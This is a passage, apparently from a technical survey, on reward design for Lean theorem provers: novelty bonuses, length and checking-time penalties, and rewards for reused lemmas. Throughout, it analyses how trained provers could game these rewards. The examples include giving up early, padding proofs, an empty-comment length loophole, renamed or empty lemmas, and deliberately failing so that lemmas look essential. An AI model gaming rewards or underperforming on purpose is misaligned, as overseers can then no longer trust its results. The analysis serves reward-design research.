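In *3D-Prover*, Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024) criticize RMaxTS for giving the same bonus for a near-copy of an existing state as for a very different one. They replace the yes-or-no test for new states with a learned measure of similarity. They trained a model on about 500,000 logged tactics to predict whether a tactic will fail, how long it will take and what state or error message will result. In doing so, the model learned to represent each tactic as a vector that reflects its predicted effect.

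The method gives no bonus. At each proof state, ReProver generates 64 tactics, and a filter keeps K of them for Lean to run. The filter tends to keep tactics to which ReProver assigns high probability and whose vectors point in different directions. The table shows results for one attempt per problem on the MiniF2F test set.

| Tactics kept | Most probable | Random | *3D-Prover* |
|---|---|---|---|
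| 8 | 22.4% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 26.5% | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| 32 | 27.8% | 27.4% | 28.2% |

The filter helps most when it has to discard the most tactics. But keeping the 16 most probable tactics worked better than keeping eight chosen by the filter, so a designer who can run more tactics gains more from doing that than from filtering.

The random filter's results show that variety alone is not enough to prove more theorems. On the validation problems, with eight tactics kept, 89% of the random filter's tactics produced distinct responses from Lean, compared with 84% when keeping the most probable tactics. Yet the random filter proved only 19.3% of the theorems, compared with 21.7% for the most probable tactics. *3D-Prover* had the most variety, at 91%, and proved the most theorems, at 25.0%.

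*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (Burton, 2026) reports a similar contrast for whole proofs. With 16 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 38 MiniF2F problems with ordinary sampling and 55 when most attempts had to begin with a different tactic. When irrelevant comments were added to the prompt instead, it solved 25. The result needs replication, because Burton's baseline solves only 17.2% of problems with 32 attempts, while Xin and colleagues report 50.0% for the same model. Part of the gain may come from fixing a problem in the set-up.

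### What a bad bonus costs a search

A flawed bonus that only steers a search, like a flawed critic, can waste attempts on facts like `h3`, but it cannot make an invalid proof count as valid. Xin and colleagues kept the bonus out of their training reward, which stayed pass-or-fail. The search influenced training only through the valid proofs it found, which they added to the supervised training data.

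The search can still waste many attempts on irrelevant states. Suppose a node has two choices. One always leads to another irrelevant new state. The other leads to a nearly finished proof, but the prover keeps failing at the same last step, so this choice adds no nodes. Under the selection formula, the search tries the second choice at most six times and then never returns to it as long as the first keeps producing new states, because the discounted count N can never exceed 100 and the term that favours rarely tried choices stops growing. Without discounting, that term would keep growing and the search would eventually return to the second choice. A designer can limit the waste by starting several separate searches, as Xin and colleagues did at their larger budgets, or by reserving some attempts for choices that have received no bonus.

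### Paying for novelty in training

In training, the same bonus would change the policy itself. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO would reinforce an attempt that adds `h3`, however small the bonus, just as it reinforces trivial lemmas. The policy could then learn to add irrelevant facts to every proof.

A designer might still want a novelty bonus to counteract distribution sharpening. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter prover trained with GRPO on Lean's verdicts alone improved at pass@1 but got worse at pass@32.

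The clearest test of novelty rewards comes from informal mathematics. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, measured novelty with a small network that learns to predict the output of a fixed random network from the language model's internal activations. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is larger on unfamiliar text. When every attempt could earn the bonus, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage". Restricting the bonus to correct answers prevented this. The model's answers were more varied, but it still became slightly worse at mathematics and lost general knowledge.

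Their remedy is to train two models. The first, the explorer, trains with the bonus, and a filter keeps its shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in total. The second, the student, imitates these solutions and then trains with a reward for correctness alone. One round of this method outperformed ordinary training with four times as many steps. The method should suit Lean well, since the kernel can check the explorer's proofs. A valid proof can still contain useless steps, but keeping the shortest proof removes some of them.

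Even a bonus given only to correct answers can make GRPO discourage some of them, as He and colleagues' bonus for unlikely proofs can. *ExTra* (2026) avoids this by adding the bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages, so correct answers that receive no bonus are not penalized. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures novelty against a frozen model, because a measure based on the current policy, like He and colleagues', shifts as the policy changes. Neither method provides any signal when every attempt fails, which is when a search needs the bonus.

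*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses potential-based shaping and presents a theorem that the best policy stays the same. However, the shaping rewards for each response add up to the diversity of the final response, so they can change which responses rank highest. A critic's score that does not return to zero at the end of an attempt can have the same effect.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the experiment closest to RMaxTS's bonus, using agents that answer questions by retrieving documents. An attempt received an extra 0.1 in reward if it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved, whether or not its answer was correct. The agent trained with this bonus gained fewer newly solved problems than one trained on correctness alone, though the two runs did not use equal compute.

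One of the more elaborate rewards that Ji and colleagues tried in Lean gave valid proofs a bonus for tactics that reduced the number of open goals, but it brought no benefit. The bonus measures progress rather than novelty, so this result is only indirect evidence about rewarding a Lean prover for reaching new states.

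## Penalising length, number of tactics and checking time

A reward that is the same for every valid proof does not favour short ones. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and, according to *ProofOptimizer*, 16 times as many characters as its counterpart in ordinary language. Long proofs are hard to read and take more time to check, and a stepwise prover needs more search to find them. They may also be worse training data. When Lample and colleagues' prover learned only from the smallest valid proofs, its success rate on Metamath's validation theorems was 11 percentage points higher.

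A designer can discourage long proofs by penalising each tactic, token or second of checking time. The main risk is that the prover avoids the penalty by not attempting long proofs.

### Tokens, tactics and seconds

Measures of length can disagree about which of two proofs is shorter. The six tactics that prove `product_form` fit into one:

```lean
  exact ⟨a - 1, b - 1, by linarith, by linarith, by ring⟩
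```

| Measure | Six-line proof | One-line proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words, numbers and symbols) | 13 | 19 |
| Tactics | 6 | 1 |
| Tactics on the longest branch | 4 | 1 |

The one-line proof has more tokens but fewer tactics, even counting the three inside `exact`, which bring its total to four. The number of tactics also depends on the software that counts them. In a log that Ji and colleagues print, a proof with three tactics has four entries because Lean lists the rule inside `rw [h]` separately.

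Checking time can disagree with both counts. *ProofOptimizer*, which trained a model to shorten Lean proofs, gives these examples:

| Problem | Original proof | Shortened proof | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality for the sides of a triangle | 5.57 s | 1.20 s | Fewer hints for `nlinarith` |
| Remainder of a negative integer | 2.50 s | 0.50 s | One call to `omega` replaced a check of 448 cases |
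| Sum of 98 terms | 0.91 s | 10.84 s | Automation wrote out the whole sum |
| Greatest common divisor | 4.87 s | 74.63 s | The proof lost a step that had settled 69 of 71 cases early |

### AlphaProof's cost per tactic

In AlphaProof, every tactic earns −1, and the return from a proof state is the total until the proof is finished. When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, Hubert and colleagues count only the subgoal with the lowest return, which is the one with the longest proof. Adding up the subgoals would be the more obvious choice. For a goal g that a tactic turns into subgoals g₁, g₂ and so on, the two rules are

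$$V_{\text{longest}}(g) = -1 + \min_i V(g_i), \qquad V_{\text{sum}}(g) = -1 + \sum_i V(g_i)$$

A tactic that closes the goal leaves no subgoals and has a value of −1. The six-line proof of `product_form` therefore has a value of −4 under the first rule and −6 under the second.

*REAP* and QEDCartographer differ in much the same way. Under AlphaProof's rule, a split into two subgoals that need five tactics each scores higher (−6) than a split into subgoals that need one and eight (−9). Summing over both subgoals reverses the ranking (−11 for the even split, −10 for the uneven one). Hubert and colleagues chose their rule because it encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

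The rule also does not penalise some padding. After the uneven split, the proof of the easy subgoal could grow from one tactic to eight without changing the return. In the extreme case, a proof in which every tactic splits its goal in two for nine levels, and the tactics at the tenth level close all the remaining goals, has 1,023 tactics and a return of only −10.

The search turns the estimated number of remaining tactics, n, into a score of 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. A goal five tactics from completion scores 0.96, and one 100 tactics away scores 0.37. At a split, the search favors the subgoal that looks hardest, so it spends less time on the easy subgoals of a split it cannot complete. If several tactics lead to the same proof state, the search keeps the one with the lowest combined measure of length in characters and running time.

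AlphaProof cannot give up early to avoid its penalty on every tactic, as a prover with that option might learn to do. An attempt ends only with a proof, a disproof or an exhausted budget. The network trains only on successful attempts, so failing quickly brings no reward. The penalty affects which proofs the search finds first and what the value estimate learns from them.

The penalty per tactic gives AlphaProof a reason to pack more work into each tactic. In the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper, AlphaProof's proof of a 2020 Olympiad inequality has only two tactics, but the first contains five calls to `linarith`. Other proofs there consist of dense lines that even an experienced Lean user would struggle to follow. The penalty may not be the cause, since any search over tactics is easier with fewer, larger steps. *REAP*, with the same penalty per tactic, showed a similar drift towards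 larger tactics.

The penalty also did not remove every useless step. AlphaProof's proof of a Putnam problem about an integral includes a separate case in which there are no real numbers. Under the longest-branch rule, the tactic that creates this split adds one unit to the penalty, and the proof of the impossible case adds nothing.

### When a short failure beats a long proof

A penalty is more dangerous in a method such as GRPO, which also learns from failed attempts. Suppose a valid proof scores 1, a failure scores 0, and each tactic subtracts 0.01 from either score. A valid proof with 120 tactics then scores 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, which is less than the −0.01 for a failure with one tactic. The table compares this rule with two that leave failures at zero.

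| Attempt | Cost on every attempt | Same cost, valid proofs only | 0.99ⁿ for a valid proof with n tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 20 tactics | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Valid, 120 tactics | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Failed, 1 tactic | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, 40 tactics | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If every attempt is penalised, a group of four containing the valid 120-tactic proof and three one-tactic failures leads GRPO to give the valid proof an advantage of −1.73 and each failure +0.58. With the final reward alone, the signs would be reversed.

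Reducing the penalty to 0.001 per tactic raises the long valid proof's score to 0.88 and ranks it first again, but giving up can still score better than trying. Suppose an attempt takes 40 tactics and succeeds with probability p. Its average reward is p − 0.04, while failing after one tactic scores −0.001, so the attempt is worthwhile only if p is above 3.9%. (At 0.01 per tactic, the threshold is 39%.) The prover would learn to give up on the hardest theorems, where it already succeeds least often.

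The problem is worse in groups without a valid proof, because the penalty is the only signal there. If one attempt stops after a single tactic and three others fail after 40, the one that stopped gets an advantage of +1.73, however small the penalty per tactic.

Applying the penalty only to valid proofs removes the reward for giving up, but a long valid proof can still score below a failure. In the third column, the 120-tactic proof still scores −0.20, while a failure scores 0. The penalty also needs a limit, so that every valid proof scores above every failure. Multiplying the reward by 0.99 for each tactic, as in the last column, achieves this because the result is always positive. ProD-RL's length discount has the same form.

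Even then, GRPO can discourage a valid proof for being long. In a group of eight with six valid 20-tactic proofs, one valid 120-tactic proof and one failure, the last column's rewards give the long proof an advantage of −1.18. If the long proof is the only valid one of the eight, its advantage is +2.65, the same as with no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages long proofs mainly on theorems that the policy usually proves, which is where a designer would want it to. It can still do harm if the long proof uses a technique that harder theorems need.

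### Rewards for the structure of a valid proof

Ji and colleagues tested three additions to the reward for a valid proof, one at a time, and left the reward for failures unchanged. The first used the number of tactics. The second used the average "power" of the tactics, from a lookup table that rates automation such as `ring` and `linarith` above basic steps. The third rewarded tactics for reducing the number of open goals. A tactic that reduces the goals from two to one earns 0.5, and one that closes the last goal earns 1. The table shows pass@32 on the 244 test problems of MiniF2F, with training started from the Kimina-based prover.

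| Reward | Problems proved | Difference from success only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | −13 problems |
| Success only | 68.4% | |
| Success and tactic count | 69.2% | +2 |
| Success and tactic power | 68.0% | −1 |
| Success and goal reduction | 67.2% | −3 |

Learning from success accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The differences between the reward designs are small enough to be chance.

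The tactic-count result is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues describe fewer tactics as a sign of elegant reasoning, but their formula adds the raw tactic count to the reward with a weight of +1, which favors longer proofs. If a valid proof otherwise earns 1 and a failure 0, a valid proof with three tactics earns 4 and one with 120 earns 121. In a group with these two proofs and two failures, the short proof would get an advantage of −0.53, almost as low as the −0.60 for each failure. The code may have used a different sign or scale from the paper, but if it used the printed formula, the gain of two problems is not evidence that penalizing length helps.

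The power reward also has a loophole. It averages over all tactics, so a prover can raise it by adding needless calls to powerful tactics as well as by replacing explicit steps with automation.

### Training a model to shorten finished proofs

*ProofOptimizer* avoids the conflict between brevity and success by using a separate 7-billion-parameter model, which takes a valid proof and tries to write a shorter one. Length is the number of tokens, excluding comments and line breaks. A name counts as one token however long it is, so abbreviating names doesn't reduce the length.

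The training data came from proof outlines that used `sorry` in place of the details. The researchers turned each gap into a separate theorem and discarded those that standard automation could prove immediately. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved about 145,000 of the rest, and these were the proofs to be shortened.

In each round of expert iteration, the model proposes four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean checks them. The software keeps the shortest valid version and trains the model on it if it is at least 20% shorter than the input. The next round starts from the shortened proofs. The training data also pairs each original proof with its latest version, so it includes larger reductions.

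The researchers also trained a version with reinforcement learning, after two rounds of expert iteration. If x is the given proof, y the new one and |x| the length of x, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|x|-|y|}{|x|} & \text{if } y \text{ is valid and } |y| \le |x| \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Returning the original proof unchanged earns zero reward, as does an invalid proof. Training subtracts the average reward of eight attempts from each attempt's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. If one attempt shortens the proof by 1% and the other seven fail, its advantage is about 0.009. Ordinary GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, would give it an advantage of 2.65, the same as for a much larger reduction.

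The test used Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs of 194 MiniF2F problems and 75 PutnamBench problems. The proofs averaged 334 tokens on MiniF2F and 1,468 on PutnamBench. A linter (a program that flags needless code) first removed tactics that left the proof state unchanged, which shortened the proofs by an average of 9.2% on MiniF2F and 7.4% on PutnamBench. The table shows how much further the models shortened the proofs on average, using one attempt or the best of 32.

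| Model | MiniF2F, 1 attempt | MiniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved single attempts but barely changed the best of 32 attempts on MiniF2F and made it worse on PutnamBench. This is the same narrowing that GRPO can cause in provers.

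Repeating the process shortened the proofs much further. The researchers sampled 64 versions of each proof, kept the shortest valid one and used it as the next input. After six such rounds and two more with 1,024 samples each, the average length was 75 tokens on MiniF2F and 811 on PutnamBench. One Putnam proof shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. Asking Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair invalid short versions helped much less, because the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals.

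The same approach shortened Seed-Prover's four published proofs from the 2025 Olympiad by 44% to 54%, using about 3,000 GPU-hours per problem. That is a lot of computation for tidying up a finished proof, but most proofs are far shorter and should need less. A designer who wants readable output can get it this way without risking the prover's success rate.

Shortened proofs were also slightly better training data. The researchers fine-tuned one model on Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, averaging 147 tokens, and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems, averaging 85. The second model did about 2% better on MiniF2F. The effect is small, but using the same theorems makes the comparison fair.

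### Checking time and hidden time limits

Most of the shortened proofs were also faster to check. Of the 75 PutnamBench proofs, 50 were more than 10% faster, including 22 that were more than 50% faster. Of the four Olympiad proofs, two barely changed in checking speed, and the other two became 1.25 and 1.81 times as fast.

To prevent slowdowns like those in the table of examples, *ProofOptimizer* repeated the shortening procedure but minimised Lean's "heartbeats" instead of proof length. Heartbeats count units of computation, so they approximate checking time even when many checks share a machine. This version produced no slower proofs on MiniF2F, and 81 of the 194 proofs had a speedup of more than 50%, compared with 56 proofs when minimising length. The proofs averaged 96 tokens instead of 75, a small drawback given that the worst slowdowns were removed.

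Many designers penalize checking time without intending to, because training software stops any check that takes too long and counts the attempt as a failure. Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, since even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it and too few attempts earned a reward. The other limits did much better. The 15-second limit was best overall, and limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30.

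Kim and Yun suggest that a moderate limit helps by discarding overly complex proofs, pushing the policy towards concise proofs that generalize better. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it directly. Their cap of 1,024 tokens per response is another hidden limit on length.

A time limit is an all-or-nothing penalty. With a limit of 15 seconds, a valid proof that takes 14 seconds earns the full reward and one that takes 16 earns none. Unlike a penalty on every tactic, a time limit never gives a quick failure more reward than a slow valid proof, because a valid proof that exceeds the limit earns zero, the same as a failure.

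However, the limit does not always favor the shorter script. At the speeds in the table of examples, the shortened proof about the greatest common divisor would fail all four limits, although the original would pass them. The shortened proof about the sum would fail the 5-second and 10-second limits. Results near a limit also depend on how busy the machine is, so the same proof can earn 1 in one run and 0 in another.

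Making the proof assistant faster reduces this problem without changing the reward. Hubert and colleagues compiled frequently used tactics such as `linarith` to C code, which made some of them six times as fast. They also limited each tactic's running time so that one slow step could not use up the time for a whole attempt.

### Looking short without being simple

A prover can exploit each measure of length. If the reward penalises only top-level tactics, the prover can put any number of steps inside one `exact`, or join tactics with `<;>`. Counting nested tactics prevents this. A penalty per token also reduces the benefit of packing steps together, but it favours a single slow call to automation over several quick explicit steps. Adding a penalty for heartbeats discourages such slow calls.

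Unreadable proofs are harder to prevent, because counts of tokens, tactics or heartbeats don't measure how clear a proof's argument is. The shortened proof of the remainder problem is just `omega`, which is ideal for someone who only needs the theorem but doesn't show why the theorem is true. AlphaProof's proof of the inequality has only two tactics but is still difficult to read.

Heavy use of automation can also make a proof depend on one version of the software. In the thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a reader tried one of AlphaProof's published proofs and got an error at `field_simp`, and another replied that this tactic had changed substantially. Long proofs can break too. *ProofOptimizer* tested Goedel-Prover-V2, which writes such proofs, and found that it solved 86 PutnamBench problems under one version of Lean's library and 75 under a later one.

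The software that measures length needs as much care as the formula. The code printed in *ProofOptimizer* removes comments before it counts tokens, but its search pattern deletes everything from the start of the first block comment to the end of the last. A proof with one block comment at the beginning and another at the end would therefore have a measured length of zero, and if it is valid, it would earn the maximum reward of 1:

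```lean
  /- start -/
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c)]
  /- end -/
```

The paper does not report that the model found this loophole, and its sample proofs are genuinely short. A pattern that stops at the end of each comment would fix the loophole, but Lean allows nested comments, so using Lean's own parser would be safer.

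## Rewarding lemmas that are reused

A prover can also shorten a proof by citing a lemma it proved while working on an earlier theorem. In library learning, the prover stores such lemmas to use on later theorems. Unlike credit for lemmas within a single proof, a reward for reuse depends on those later theorems.

A lemma's usefulness is harder to reward than its truth. The kernel can check the lemma's proof immediately, and the result never changes. Its usefulness becomes clear only when later proofs need it, perhaps many training rounds after the policy wrote it. Usefulness also depends on the rest of the library, because a lemma stops being useful once the library contains a more general one.

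### Three measures of usefulness

Let ℓ be a lemma in a library 𝓛, and T a set of later theorems. A designer could reward the number of later proofs that cite ℓ, the length it saves, or its effect on the success rate:

$$U(\ell) = \#\{x\in T : p_x \text{ cites } \ell\}$$

$$C(\ell) = \sum_{x\in T}\big(|p_x^{-\ell}|-|p_x|\big) - |\ell|$$

$$\Delta(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\big(P(x\mid\mathcal{L}) - P(x\mid\mathcal{L}\setminus\{\ell\})\big)$$

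Here p_x is the proof of x, and p_x^{−ℓ} is the shortest known proof of x that does not cite ℓ. The length |ℓ| is the number of tokens in the lemma's statement and proof, and P is the chance that the prover proves x with the given library.

In an invented example, a prover with a library of three lemmas proves 24 of 40 later theorems. The lemma `square` states that x² ≥ 0, which is already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The lemma `ratio` states that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for positive a and b, which the prover can easily prove again. The lemma `schur` is Schur's inequality, which the prover proved once by luck and can't prove again.

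| Lemma | Tokens in the lemma | Tokens saved per use | Citations | Length saved | Success rate lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `square` | 12 | 0 | 20 | −12 | 0 |
| `ratio` | 30 | 25 | 8 | 170 | 0 |
| `schur` | 120 | 110 | 2 | 100 | 5 points |

Each measure ranks a different lemma first. If the aim is to prove more theorems, only the third ranks the right one first. The citation count does worst because it favors basic, convenient lemmas. Similarly, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that centrality in Mathlib's dependency network reflects the infrastructure of the Lean language rather than mathematical relevance.

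The success measure takes a lot of compute because the prover has to attempt theorems again without the lemma. The designer can reduce this by retrying only the theorems whose proofs cite the lemma, since the other proofs remain valid. The measure also fails when lemmas overlap. Suppose the library gains a generalization of `schur`. Removing just one version now loses no theorems, so each scores zero, even though removing both would lose two. A fairer method is to average a lemma's contribution over every order in which the lemmas could have been added to the library. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, credits each version with one theorem, but it requires testing the prover with many partial libraries.

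An older formula avoids repeated attempts. *Lemma Mining over HOL Light* (2013) scores the unnamed lemmas inside existing proofs to decide which ones deserve a name:

$$Q_1(\ell) = \frac{U(\ell)\,D(\ell)}{S(\ell)}$$

U counts the lemma's direct and indirect uses, D counts what it depends on, and S is the number of symbols in its statement. A high D suggests the lemma would be hard to derive again. The formula is a rule for selecting lemmas and is not used to train a prover.

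### Over 20,000 lemmas, of which one was reused

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a growing library of Isabelle lemmas, called "skills". A language model, the prover, lists lemmas that might help with a problem, retrieves similar ones from the library and writes a proof. A second process, the evolver, generalizes stored lemmas and tries to prove the ones the prover listed. Isabelle checks each lemma before it enters the library. Both processes work by prompting alone, so lemmas are reused only through retrieval, and no model is rewarded for reusing them.

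In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched the published logs for evidence of reuse. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 appeared in the prompts that produced successful proofs. Exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. A looser search for the lemmas' names found six that appeared in two solutions and none in three.

They also gave each problem its own library, so that lemmas could not pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. They suggest that the system's gains come mainly from self-correction, since the evolver retries lemmas that failed.

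In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) looked for lemmas that the prover had reused with changes, by measuring how much of a lemma's text would have to be deleted or replaced for it to appear in a proof. Retrieved lemmas often resembled part of one proof, but they were no more likely than other lemmas to resemble parts of two proofs.

The follow-up also found that an attempt with LEGO-Prover took about 6 times as much compute as one with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library, and 14 times as much when the model was o3-mini. The table shows the share of MiniF2F test problems solved.

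| Model and share of the test set | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The library seems to help the two stronger models, but not when compute is equal. The samples for those models are small, but the result for GPT-4o-mini covers the full test set. The critique is convincing about LEGO-Prover but less so about library learning in general, because MiniF2F's problems are varied and the 2024 paper concedes that its test sets may have offered few chances for reuse.

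### A smaller library with more reuse

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to the critique, and the two papers share an author, Xujie Si. It builds a separate library of lemmas for each area of mathematics from a set of training problems. In the "wake" stage, it tries to prove these problems and breaks the hard ones into smaller theorems. In the "sleep" stage, it groups the smaller theorems by meaning and asks a language model for general lemmas that would help prove each group. It discards near-duplicates and lemmas that it can't prove. When the library is full, it also removes the least-used lemmas, which keeps the total below 100.

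The table shows how often DreamProver used the stored lemmas on new problems, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the language model.

| Area | Lemmas stored | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proved theorems that used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

This is far more reuse than in LEGO-Prover. But among the lemmas that were used at all, only those about inequalities were reused much, averaging 2.7 uses each. In the other two areas, the average was about 1.2 or 1.3, so most of these lemmas helped with a single test theorem.

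A lemma can be used without being necessary, so removing the whole library gives better evidence. Without it, the system proved 55 of 154 inequalities, down from 104. With a library built in one pass instead of refined repeatedly, it proved 76. When the single pass also skipped the grouping by meaning, the library became too large to search well, and the system proved 53, slightly fewer than with no library.

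DreamProver also used 48% fewer output tokens per test problem than Hilbert, a comparable agent without a persistent library. That figure excludes the computation used to build the library, which saves tokens overall only if the prover is used on enough similar problems. The usage counts only determine which lemmas to keep and are not used to train any model, so the results do not show what would happen if a policy were rewarded for reuse.

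### Other systems that use or predict usefulness

Seed-Prover's lemma pool serves one problem at a time. It stores each lemma's statement, proof, difficulty and dependencies, so that one attempt can build on lemmas from another. For the hardest problems, the system passes hundreds of the best-ranked lemmas to the final stage of the search. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes lemmas of this kind as scaffolding, which such systems often discard afterwards. Reuse is a selection rule here too, but the model can also learn to use lemmas it receives, because training prompts sometimes include proved lemmas and a valid proof is rewarded. The model gets no extra reward for writing lemmas that help with other problems.

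In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the parts of finished Metamath proofs that human authors would have stated as separate theorems. On unseen proofs, it recovered 19.6% of the human choices. From the existing library, it extracted 16 new theorems, each used 733.5 times on average in the rewritten proofs. A prover trained on the rewritten proofs proved more test theorems than one trained on the originals. The network learned from human choices rather than from a reward for reuse, so the high usage is independent evidence that the theorems were useful.

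Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, try to predict usefulness before any reuse occurs. Their agent begins with three axioms of propositional logic and one inference rule. Whenever its search reaches a theorem, intended or not, the policy trains on the steps that led there. To build the library, the software first drops theorems that are special cases of others. It then prefers those that the policy seldom proves again, using the estimate

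$$\hat p = \frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

for m successes in n attempts. A theorem that failed all of 8 attempts scores 0.1 and one that failed all of 98 scores 0.01, so the second has priority. The agent can then use each selected theorem as a single step.

After six rounds, the library had 38 theorems, and the agent had proved 30% of 30 textbook problems. Giving the library to GPT-4o and GPT-5 also raised their success rates. This is good evidence that the theorems are useful, because those models had no part in choosing them. Reuse is again a selection rule, and the method has no numerical reward.

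Two projects from 2025 come closer to a reward. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* trains a model from scratch to propose and prove theorems, and builds usefulness into that training. It counts a theorem as useful if later proofs reuse it and if it makes proofs more likely. The second criterion resembles the success measure above. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) rewards the discovery of concepts from a fixed list of well-known ones. A language model writes and improves programs that score how interesting a concept is, and the method keeps the programs that lead to the most discoveries. The paper calls this score an intrinsic reward, but the score guides a fixed search procedure and does not train a policy.

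A designer may be able to reward useful lemmas without waiting to see whether they are reused. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) predicted which Mathlib theorems mathematicians had singled out, for example by naming them or listing them as main results. Using only the statement, the proof and the results they build on, his model ranked a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one 78% to 83% of the time. Adding data on later use changed this rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. For definitions, however, later use was the better predictor.

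However, what mathematicians single out may differ from what helps a prover. The model was also poor at distinguishing a theorem from dull variants of it. Once Gangloff removed features that revealed the answer, the model ranked the original first in only 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice. A policy trained on such a score could learn to produce the dull variants.

### What the removal test catches

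A policy that earns reward for reuse controls both the lemmas and the proofs that cite them. In the simplest form of gaming, it adds a needless citation, for example by writing `linarith [h, square x]` where `linarith [h]` would do. Two other tricks need special lemmas:

```lean
lemma square (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg x

lemma step {P Q : Prop} (hp : P) (h : P → Q) : Q := h hp
```

The first gives an existing library result a new name. The second, that Q follows from P and "P implies Q", is empty but so general that a prover could use it in place of `have` in almost any proof. A fourth trick is to split one lemma into several.

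In the low-compute version of the removal test, Lean re-checks a finished proof without the lemma, as ProD-RL's filter does. The high-compute version also has the prover try to find a new proof without the lemma.

| Trick | Citation count | Length saved | Delete and re-check | Delete and prove again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless citation | rewards it | penalizes it | catches it | catches it |
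| Library result under a new name | rewards it | penalizes it | misses it | catches it |
| General but empty lemma | rewards it | penalizes it | misses it | catches it |
| One hard lemma split into four | rewards it | penalizes it | misses it | rewards it |

Re-checking a proof without the lemma catches only needless citations. If a proof contains `exact square (a - b)`, deleting `square` breaks the proof, so the lemma looks essential. The prover would easily find `exact sq_nonneg (a - b)` instead, but the test doesn't include that search. A designer can catch plain renaming with less computation by using the tactic `exact?`, which searches for an existing result that closes the goal. A designer who ran it on every new lemma before storage would reject `square`.

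The length measure catches all four tricks only if it compares each proof with the shortest known alternative. If it instead compared the proof with a version that has the lemma's proof copied in, a needless citation would look like a saving. Expanding every definition and lemma to primitive symbols, as *Compression is all you need* (2026) does to measure the structure of Mathlib, would be worse as a reward, because a lemma that only renames a deep theorem would get credit for the whole theory beneath it.

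Splitting a lemma into parts is the hardest trick to stop. Suppose the policy divides `schur` into four parts that the prover can't prove again, and both theorems need all four. Removing any one part loses both theorems, so each part receives credit for two and the total is eight. The Shapley value would give each part half a theorem, for a correct total of two. The length measure also works here, since the extra citations reduce the total saving from 100 tokens to 40. The formula from *Lemma Mining over HOL Light* can reward splitting. If a lemma joins two facts, and each half has the same uses but half the dependencies and half the symbols, each half scores as much as the original, so using the score as a reward would double the total.

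Some AI-written libraries already contain many single-use lemmas. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) found that declarations used exactly once make up 61% of the text in Atlas, one such library, compared with 31% in Mathlib. Most of these declarations form chains in which each lemma is used only by the next. Atlas also makes 37% of its declarations private, so no other file can use them, compared with 1% in Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino caution that differences in subject, purpose and age may explain part of such gaps. Still, a reward that counts citations would credit every lemma in a chain of single-use lemmas.

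The compute-intensive test also creates a loophole if the policy being trained makes the repeated attempts, because it could make its lemmas look essential by failing whenever they are missing. A frozen copy of the prover or a different model should make those attempts instead.

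## Combining added rewards with the kernel-checked final reward

A designer who adds an auxiliary reward usually keeps the final reward too and must decide how to combine them. It is tempting to call any combination safe because the kernel still checks every finished proof. But "safe" can mean three different things:

- Soundness: the system never accepts a false proof.
- Unchanged optimum: the policy that earns the most combined reward is also the policy that proves the most theorems.
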